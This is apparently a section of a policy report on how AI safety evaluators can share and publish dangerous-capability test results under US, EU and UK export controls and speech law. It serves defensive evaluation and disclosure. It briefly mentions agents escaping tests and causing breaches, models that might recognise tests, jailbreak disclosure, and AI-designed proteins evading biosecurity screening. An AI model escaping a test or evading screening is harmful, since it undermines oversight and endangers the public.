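American law restricts weapons information more tightly than test scores. Sending China an unpublished method for producing a listed pathogen requires a BIS licence, because China is not in the Australia Group. Sending it military know-how requires permission that the State Department would almost certainly refuse, and sending it nuclear weapons data is prohibited. An American would also need a licence to send attack tools to a Chinese government institute, even just to show what a model can do.

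The recipient may also be on the Entity List. BIS added Zhipu, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, to the list in January 2025. If a tester in San Francisco wants to show Zhipu an unpublished GLM answer that contains technology subject to the EAR, she needs to check whether she needs a licence, even though the model is Zhipu's own. The EAR cover technology located in the United States, and her copy is there.

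Scores, explanations of the scoring and published benchmarks can generally be sent to Beijing without a licence. Both countries therefore leave some room for exchanging methods.

### What the US–China dialogue has produced

When Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The White House named the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The meeting produced no formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

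Early in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

The leaders met again for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent later said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting includes this. There is no public sign that the two sides exchanged testing methods or that the incident channel is working. They may have made progress in private. The leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December.

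For the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The two governments would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and would probably need to assign technical staff. Australia learned of the Medicare breach almost a month after OpenAI had recorded it internally, and a similar delay would defeat the purpose of the channel.

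Secrecy and export rules should hinder warnings about an escaped agent less than they hinder testing, because a first warning does not need to include a transcript or working exploit code.

### Testing downloadable models at home

A country does not need another government's cooperation to test a model whose weights anyone can download. AISI tested two Chinese models of this kind, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Because it could run them on its own servers, the developers did not have to approve or see the questions and could not withdraw access halfway through. Chinese laboratories did not have to send any findings abroad.

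AISI still has to obey British law on what the models produce. If it wants to send a dangerous answer to a partner abroad, it also needs to check the export rules, wherever the model came from. However, it may not need to send the answer, because it can tell the partner which version of the model it used, how it set up the test and what kind of problem it found. The partner can then download the same weights and test them itself.

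The main disadvantage is that testers can download the weights only after the developer has released them, when criminals can download them too. AISI also has no right to the developer's training records, which might explain where a dangerous ability came from. The arrangement also favours countries that want to test Chinese models, because American developers keep most of their strongest models closed, so a laboratory in Beijing cannot download a model like the San Francisco developer's.

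### Ways to share less

Partners who cannot exchange everything have several ways to exchange something.

| What they do | What it protects | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| Share scores and keep the transcripts | Dangerous answers and the developer's secrets | The partner cannot check the grading or see why the model failed |
| Use the same method with separate questions | Each country's questions and answer keys | Scores are hard to compare |
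| Let a neutral third party see both sides | The questions from the developer and the model from the evaluator | Both must trust the third party, which may need licences of its own |
| Test inside a sealed part of a computer chip | The same, if it works | Testers cannot easily adapt their questions; the technology is immature |

Institutes should at least report refusals, wrong answers and technical failures separately, because a score alone doesn't distinguish between them. Suppose two models each score 30 out of 100 on questions about toxins, but the first refuses the other 70 questions while the second answers them incorrectly. The first model may know the other 70 answers and become dangerous as soon as somebody removes its safeguards. Institutes can usually report this breakdown without revealing any controlled information.

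Scores are harder to compare when each institute uses its own questions. If a model scores 60 per cent on Britain's questions and 50 per cent on Singapore's, the British questions may be easier. With 156 questions in each set, as in the joint test of agents, chance alone could also produce a gap of about 11 percentage points, even if both sets were equally hard. The institutes can reduce the first problem by adding a shared set of harmless questions, and the second by asking more questions.

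Even within a single test, the evaluator and the developer may each need something that the other wants to keep private. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this a mutual privacy problem. For example, the evaluator may need to see the model's internal numbers, which the developer wants to protect. The developer may want to watch the test to make sure the evaluator keeps to the rules, but it would then see the questions, which the evaluator wants to keep private.

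Evaluators have good reasons to hide questions, because questions about weapons may be dangerous in themselves and a developer that has seen the questions could train its next model on them, perhaps by accident. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen's cars, whose software recognised official emissions tests from signs such as steering wheel position.

In an ordinary remote test the questions pass through the developer's servers. Some developers offer not to keep them, but the evaluator cannot easily verify that. Technical methods could replace trust with proof, although none is ready for a full dangerous-capability evaluation:

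- With a zero-knowledge proof, one side proves mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. A developer could prove that a particular model produced a score without showing anyone the weights. The proposals that Bucknall and colleagues reviewed still let the developer see the whole test, so they protect the model but not the questions.
- A secure enclave is a sealed part of a chip whose contents even the computer's operator should not be able to read. The evaluator puts in the questions, the developer puts in the model, and only the score comes out. In an early demonstration the enclave could run only benchmarks, and the evaluator learned the model's architecture.

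Parties using an enclave still need export advice. The EAR exclude some transfers of unclassified know-how that stays encrypted from sender to recipient, but the enclave must decrypt the questions before the model can answer them. It is unclear whether the exclusion still applies at that point. The exclusion would not apply to an enclave in China, because it does not cover know-how deliberately stored there.

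In the hypothetical case, if AISI wants to warn Singapore's institute about the developer's model, it should ask the developer for consent to send the scores, the refusal rates and a general description of the errors. If the institute wants to check these results, the developer can give it an account to put its own questions to the model. The institute could still receive a controlled answer, so the developer should at first allow only questions about harmless organisms, and apply for a licence before allowing others.

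## Publishing methods and results

Under American rules on dual-use know-how, the San Francisco developer may need a licence to show one Singaporean biologist a method for producing a listed pathogen, but not to post the same method publicly on its website. These rules don't restrict publishing, and they largely stop applying once information is public. The rules on military and nuclear information and the European rules on dual-use know-how are stricter, and may require permission to publish something for the first time.

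### First publication under the EAR and the ITAR

The EAR's exclusion for published know-how, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 734.7 Published*, also covers a manuscript sent to foreign co-authors, editors or reviewers, as long as the sender intends the information to become public if the journal accepts it. In one example from an older official list of questions and answers, *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*, a researcher needs no licence to send her paper to a foreign journal.

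The exclusion covers only material intended for publication, which can be a problem for evaluators, who often want reviewers to see more than the public will. If the developer sends a foreign reviewer a paper and a confidential annex describing the pathogen method, the exclusion covers the paper but not the annex.

BIS can also narrow the exclusion. For example, files that a machine can use directly to make a gun remain subject to the EAR even after someone posts them online. The August 2026 text has no such exception for biology, but BIS could add one.

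*§ 120.34 Public domain* (2022), in the Code of Federal Regulations, lists eight routes into the public domain under the ITAR, including patents and open conferences in the United States. One route allows public release in any form, but only after the responsible government agency approves it. Unlike the EAR, the list does not mention manuscripts intended for journal publication.

The U.S. Department of State has claimed that a person needs approval before making technical data public by any means. Its proposed rule, *International Traffic in Arms* (2015), would have added this requirement to the definition of public domain, and the department said the requirement was "not new". It never adopted the proposal. If the department is right, the public-domain exclusion protects people who repeat technical data but not the person who first publishes it.

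The law firm Stagg challenged the department's position. It wanted to use technical data from bookshops and libraries in its lectures, even though the government had never approved the data's release. In *Stagg, P.C. v. U.S. Dept. of State* (Leval, 2020), a federal appeals court held that the firm needed no licence to republish this data or merely to combine several pieces of it. This would not apply if the firm changed the data's technical content, because the changed version would no longer be public.

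The court then dismissed the case without deciding whether the ITAR's licensing system violates the First Amendment. It also left open the government's narrower claim that combining public data can create new technical data when someone with the necessary expertise combines it to apply it to a military item. That is close to what happens when a weapons expert tests a capable model. A report can safely quote six library books side by side, but *Stagg* offers little protection if the report prints a working design that the model derived from them.

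In 1981, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Constitutionality of the Proposed Revision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* concluded that even a narrowed ITAR rule on technical data could be unconstitutional in some applications. The Department thought the government could require licences for arrangements to help foreign enterprises acquire or use technology. On that reasoning, a public report is harder to restrict than a consulting contract.

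According to NNSA guidance, a developer that wants clearance has to ask the Department of Energy about information on the nuclear fuel cycle and DDTC about anything on the Munitions List.

### Europe and the influenza paper

EU export rules exempt public information, basic research and the minimum information needed for a patent application, but they have no equivalent of the American provision on manuscripts. Under a literal reading, posting a listed method from Paris where people outside the EU can read it is an export, because the method is not yet public when it is posted.

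Britain's dual-use rules raise the same problem. The Export Control Act 2002 lets a control order restrict publication, or communication in the ordinary course of research, only when necessary. But this safeguard applies to orders made under the Act, so it helps more with Britain's military list than with the dual-use regulation retained from EU law.

The best-known European dispute concerned H5N1 bird flu, which Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus MC, a hospital and research centre in Rotterdam, altered in 2011 so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Fouchier wanted to publish the work in the American journal *Science*, but the Dutch government told him he needed an export licence first. He applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012. *Science* published the paper that June.

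Erasmus MC went to court anyway, to establish that Fouchier had never needed a licence. In September 2013, a court in Haarlem ruled for the government. It held that the work had a practical aim and so was not basic research, and that the paper went beyond public information even though its techniques were known. An appeal court in Amsterdam set that ruling aside in July 2015, but only because Erasmus MC already had the licence and so had nothing to gain from the case.

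A Dutch evaluator whose report contains a new pathogen method should still expect the government to ask for a licence before the manuscript leaves the country. The Haarlem court's reasoning would also make it hard to argue that a method is already public because the model assembled it from known techniques. But the ruling no longer stands, and another EU country could interpret the exemptions differently.

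### American court cases on publication

In 1979, the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer, on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said he had used only unclassified sources. The government invoked the Atomic Energy Act and asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop publication. It argued that it could restrain the publication of even public facts if somebody had "synthesized and collated" them into a work that would cause immediate, direct and irreparable harm.

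Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, granted a preliminary injunction against the technical parts of the article. He identified concepts in it that he had not found in public sources. He doubted that it was a do-it-yourself guide but thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends. He also reasoned that a later court could correct a wrongful ban, while wrongly allowing publication could contribute to a nuclear war that nobody could reverse.

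The injunction did not keep the secret for long. MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc*, an encyclopedia entry, describes how physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it. The government dropped its case, an appeals court vacated the injunction, and the magazine published the article that November.

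Warren's reasoning fits AI models fairly well. He gave weight to the skill Morland had needed to recognise relevant facts, ask the right questions and guess correctly, and a capability test measures much the same skill in a model. But his order was preliminary, and no appeals court endorsed it. It also relied on a statute specific to nuclear information, so a government would need another legal basis to stop a report on pathogens.

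In the encryption case, by contrast, the court ruled against the government. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program, and the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish it because the ITAR treated encryption as a military item. Bernstein sued, and in 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing requirement violated the First Amendment because it was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a restriction imposed before publication.

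The government moved most encryption to the EAR, but an appeals panel ruled for Bernstein in 1999. The panel objected that officials had too much discretion and that applicants could not properly challenge a refusal in court. The court then withdrew the panel's opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, and the rehearing never produced a decision.

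*Bernstein* is most useful for a report that prints exploit code. It also helps with a laboratory protocol in plain English, which is at least as clearly speech as a computer program is. But the opinion was withdrawn, so it is not binding, and a judge may be less sympathetic to a method for making a toxin than to software that protects people's messages.

A later case about printable guns shows how a court might respond. Defense Distributed, a company that wanted to post the design files online, asked the trial court to suspend the ITAR's restrictions while its lawsuit continued. The court refused, giving priority to national security, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal without deciding whether the restrictions were constitutional (Davis, 2016).

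None of these cases settles whether a government can stop a developer from publishing a dangerous answer from its model. In the cases about the bomb, the encryption program and the virus, the information came out or the government changed its rules before a higher court had to decide. A developer that published such an answer could become the first test case, and its employees could face prosecution while the courts decided.

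### Distributing instructions

Besides export rules, some criminal laws apply even to information that is already public. Under 18 U.S.C. 842(p), it is a federal crime to distribute information on making or using explosives or weapons of mass destruction if the distributor intends it to be used for a federal crime of violence, or gives it to a particular person knowing that the recipient intends to use it for one. The maximum sentence is 20 years.

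An evaluator who publishes a report for general readers in order to make models safer does neither. Anyone who sends the withheld annex to a stranger who has written that he wants it for an attack commits the offence, even if the stranger described himself as a researcher.

Section 2 of Britain's Terrorism Act 2006 prohibits distributing a "terrorist publication". This can be one that is likely to be useful to somebody preparing an act of terrorism, but only if at least some likely readers would understand that the material is there wholly or mainly for that purpose. The offence covers recklessness as well as intention, and the maximum sentence is 15 years.

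An ordinary evaluation report does not meet that definition, because readers can see that its purpose is to assess a model. The risk grows if someone removes the analysis and circulates only the instructions the model wrote, perhaps as a separate file with a sensational name. The contractor in London should therefore never release raw answers separately from the report, even if the report includes them.

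The contractor's British readers may need a reasonable excuse just to download the report if it contains detailed instructions useful to terrorists.

### One report, several speech laws

Once the developer posts its report, people can read it in London, Paris and Singapore. The First Amendment limits what American authorities can do to the developer, but it gives the contractor no defence in a British court. European human rights law also protects publication, but governments can restrict it for reasons such as national security if the restriction is necessary and proportionate.

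The risk is greatest where the publisher has people or assets. A British prosecutor could do little to an American researcher who stays in the United States, but could do much more to a developer with a London office or to a co-author in Britain. Blocking British readers from the web page would not solve this, because the co-author would still be in Britain and anyone elsewhere could copy the report and send it there.

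It is easier to write one public version that satisfies the strictest relevant law. The developer should write that version first and add only what its lawyers have cleared. If it instead writes a complete report and removes the dangerous parts at the end, foreign co-authors who commented on early drafts may already have received a controlled method.

### How evaluators publish

Many evaluators publish scores without the questions. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Götting and colleagues (2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 model answered 43.8 per cent correctly, while expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own fields. They kept the questions private, partly so that developers could not train models on them. Readers therefore cannot judge whether the questions were fair.

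Evaluators can reduce this problem by publishing a few harmless sample questions, explaining who wrote and checked the rest, and letting an outside expert inspect the full set.

Evaluators also redact reports, usually by moving sensitive material to a confidential annex. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, including how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers may redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe the type of redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

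Other evaluators delay publication to give developers and software suppliers time to fix what the test found. A delay should have an end date and a named person responsible for the fix, because otherwise a developer can postpone an embarrassing report indefinitely. Delaying helps little when a model's weights are already public, since the developer cannot fix the copies people have downloaded.

The contractor should negotiate these terms before it starts testing. A reasonable contract would give the developer 20 working days to identify trade secrets and dangerous details in a draft. The developer should have no right to change the conclusions. If the two sides disagree about a passage, an outside expert acceptable to both should decide.

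### The DNA-screening study

The *Science* study that Bloomfield and colleagues cite is a good example of giving vetted readers access to withheld material. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen orders for sequences from dangerous organisms. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann and colleagues tested whether AI could disguise harmful proteins well enough to get past this software.

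Researchers used AI design tools to generate more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 proteins of concern, and ran the corresponding DNA sequences through four screening programs. Some programs missed many of the altered versions. The researchers then worked with the suppliers to improve the programs. The updated programs caught, on average, about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to still work. The study took place entirely on computers, so nobody knows how many of the altered proteins would have been harmful.

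Publishing all 70,000 sequences would have let other scientists check the results, but it would also have given attackers disguised sequences, including some that the repaired software still missed. The researchers published the overall results in the article and gave the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), an independent organisation in Geneva.

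IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by how much harm it could do. Applicants state who they are, where they work and what they want the data for. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and applicants must sign an agreement on use and confidentiality before they receive anything. The arrangement also provides for releasing material when it becomes less dangerous, and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS cannot continue.

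The main strength of this system is that the study's authors do not choose who may check their work. A developer that runs its own access scheme can turn away its critics, and outsiders will not know whether it did so for safety reasons. The main weakness is that a committee will probably approve a professor at a famous university more readily than an independent researcher with the same skills.

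Export rules that would not apply to full publication also apply to vetted access. A confidentiality agreement restricts further sharing, so the withheld material does not count as published under the EAR. If an American developer gave IBBIS a transcript containing a listed pathogen method, sending it to Geneva would usually need no licence, but passing it on to a reader in Singapore could need one. The committee would therefore have to check each applicant's nationality and location as well as their motives.

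The law perversely makes it harder to share with 20 vetted readers than to publish to the whole internet. Bloomfield and colleagues propose a licence exception for testing, and BIS could remove most of the obstacles by extending it to approved access schemes.

### CAISI stops publishing

The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had suddenly stopped issuing public reports on how safely AI systems performed. The White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions about the centre.

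In September 2025, CAISI published a useful evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models with American models on 19 benchmarks. It disclosed which models it had chosen and how it had tested them, so readers could argue about whether the comparison was fair.

For most of CAISI's evaluations, the public cannot check which version of the model CAISI tested, whether the safeguards were on, how well the model did, or whether the developer fixed any problems before release. The public also cannot compare CAISI's unpublished results with AISI's to see whether the two institutes agree about the same model.

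Some critics quoted by the Associated Press worry that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. The story gives no example of this, and an agency that reports to the White House might gain influence and money. But if an agency doesn't publish its findings, outsiders can't tell whether it is quietly getting dangerous models repaired or softening its findings.

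CAISI could keep its questions and the models' most dangerous answers secret and still publish the model's name, the date, the subjects tested, the type of access and a general result. If the general result is too sensitive to publish for a few weeks, CAISI could publish the rest and announce when it will release the result.

### How much a report should reveal

The case for secrecy is strongest for instructions. Warren accepted that other countries might eventually build a hydrogen bomb anyway, but thought delaying them was still valuable. Delaying access to a working method for a toxin is also valuable, because a reader could use it long after the developer had repaired the model.

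The conclusions are the most valuable part of a test to publish. They let other testers look for mistakes, customers decide whether to trust the model, and governments prepare. None of these readers needs the method. Judge Warren similarly found no plausible reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy.

Even a conclusion can be dangerous if it is too specific. If an evaluator reports that one downloadable model is unusually good at helping with a particular toxin, an attacker learns which model to download and what to ask it, and nobody can recall the copies. The evaluator should publish the model's name and the general field, and give the name of the toxin only to the developer and to authorities that can lawfully receive it.

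A reader who sees only a general conclusion has to trust the people who saw the rest. In the hypothetical case, AISI could read the developer's transcripts under its access agreement and publish a short statement on whether they support the report. The statement would be more convincing than the developer's own assurance, although AISI has some reason to avoid criticising the developer because it depends on the developer for future access.

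### What the developer can print

The developer's report can contain the following.

| Material | Print | Leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, test dates, testers, depth of access, whether safeguards were on | In full | Testers' names, if they object |
| Scores, refusals, wrong answers, and how many answers a person graded | In full for most subjects | Breakdowns so narrow that they identify a particular weapon or toxin |
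| Questions and answer keys | A few harmless examples | The rest, even where every fact is public |
| Biological and chemical answers | A general description of what the model could and could not do | Methods, sequences and corrections by experts |
| Answers on military items | A general result, after legal review | All technical data, unless DDTC approves its release |
| Nuclear weapons tests | Only wording that NNSA has cleared | Everything else |
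| Illegal images | Results of the filter tests, and a statement that nobody tested the model directly | Any image |
| Terrorist instructions | Scores and a general description | The instructions |
| Jailbreaks | A summary at first, and the technique once the developer has fixed it | Prompts that still work, on this model or another |
| Software flaws and exploits | The number found and how serious they were, with details after the supplier's fix | Working exploit code for systems that many users have not updated |
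| Agents that left the test | What happened and what the developer changed, after it has told the victims | Victims' private data |

The report should also list every subject that the developer did not test, or tested without the best available expert, and give the reason, so that readers do not mistake a gap for a good result. A reason such as "We did not test this because our specialist needed a licence" is embarrassing but harmless to publish.

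Before publication, the contractor and AISI each check the draft against British law and their own agreements with the developer. NNSA clears the sentence on nuclear weapons, and the developer's export lawyer checks the biology and military sections. If a review is unfinished by the release date, the developer should publish the cleared sections, mark the missing one as awaiting review, and name the organisation reviewing it.
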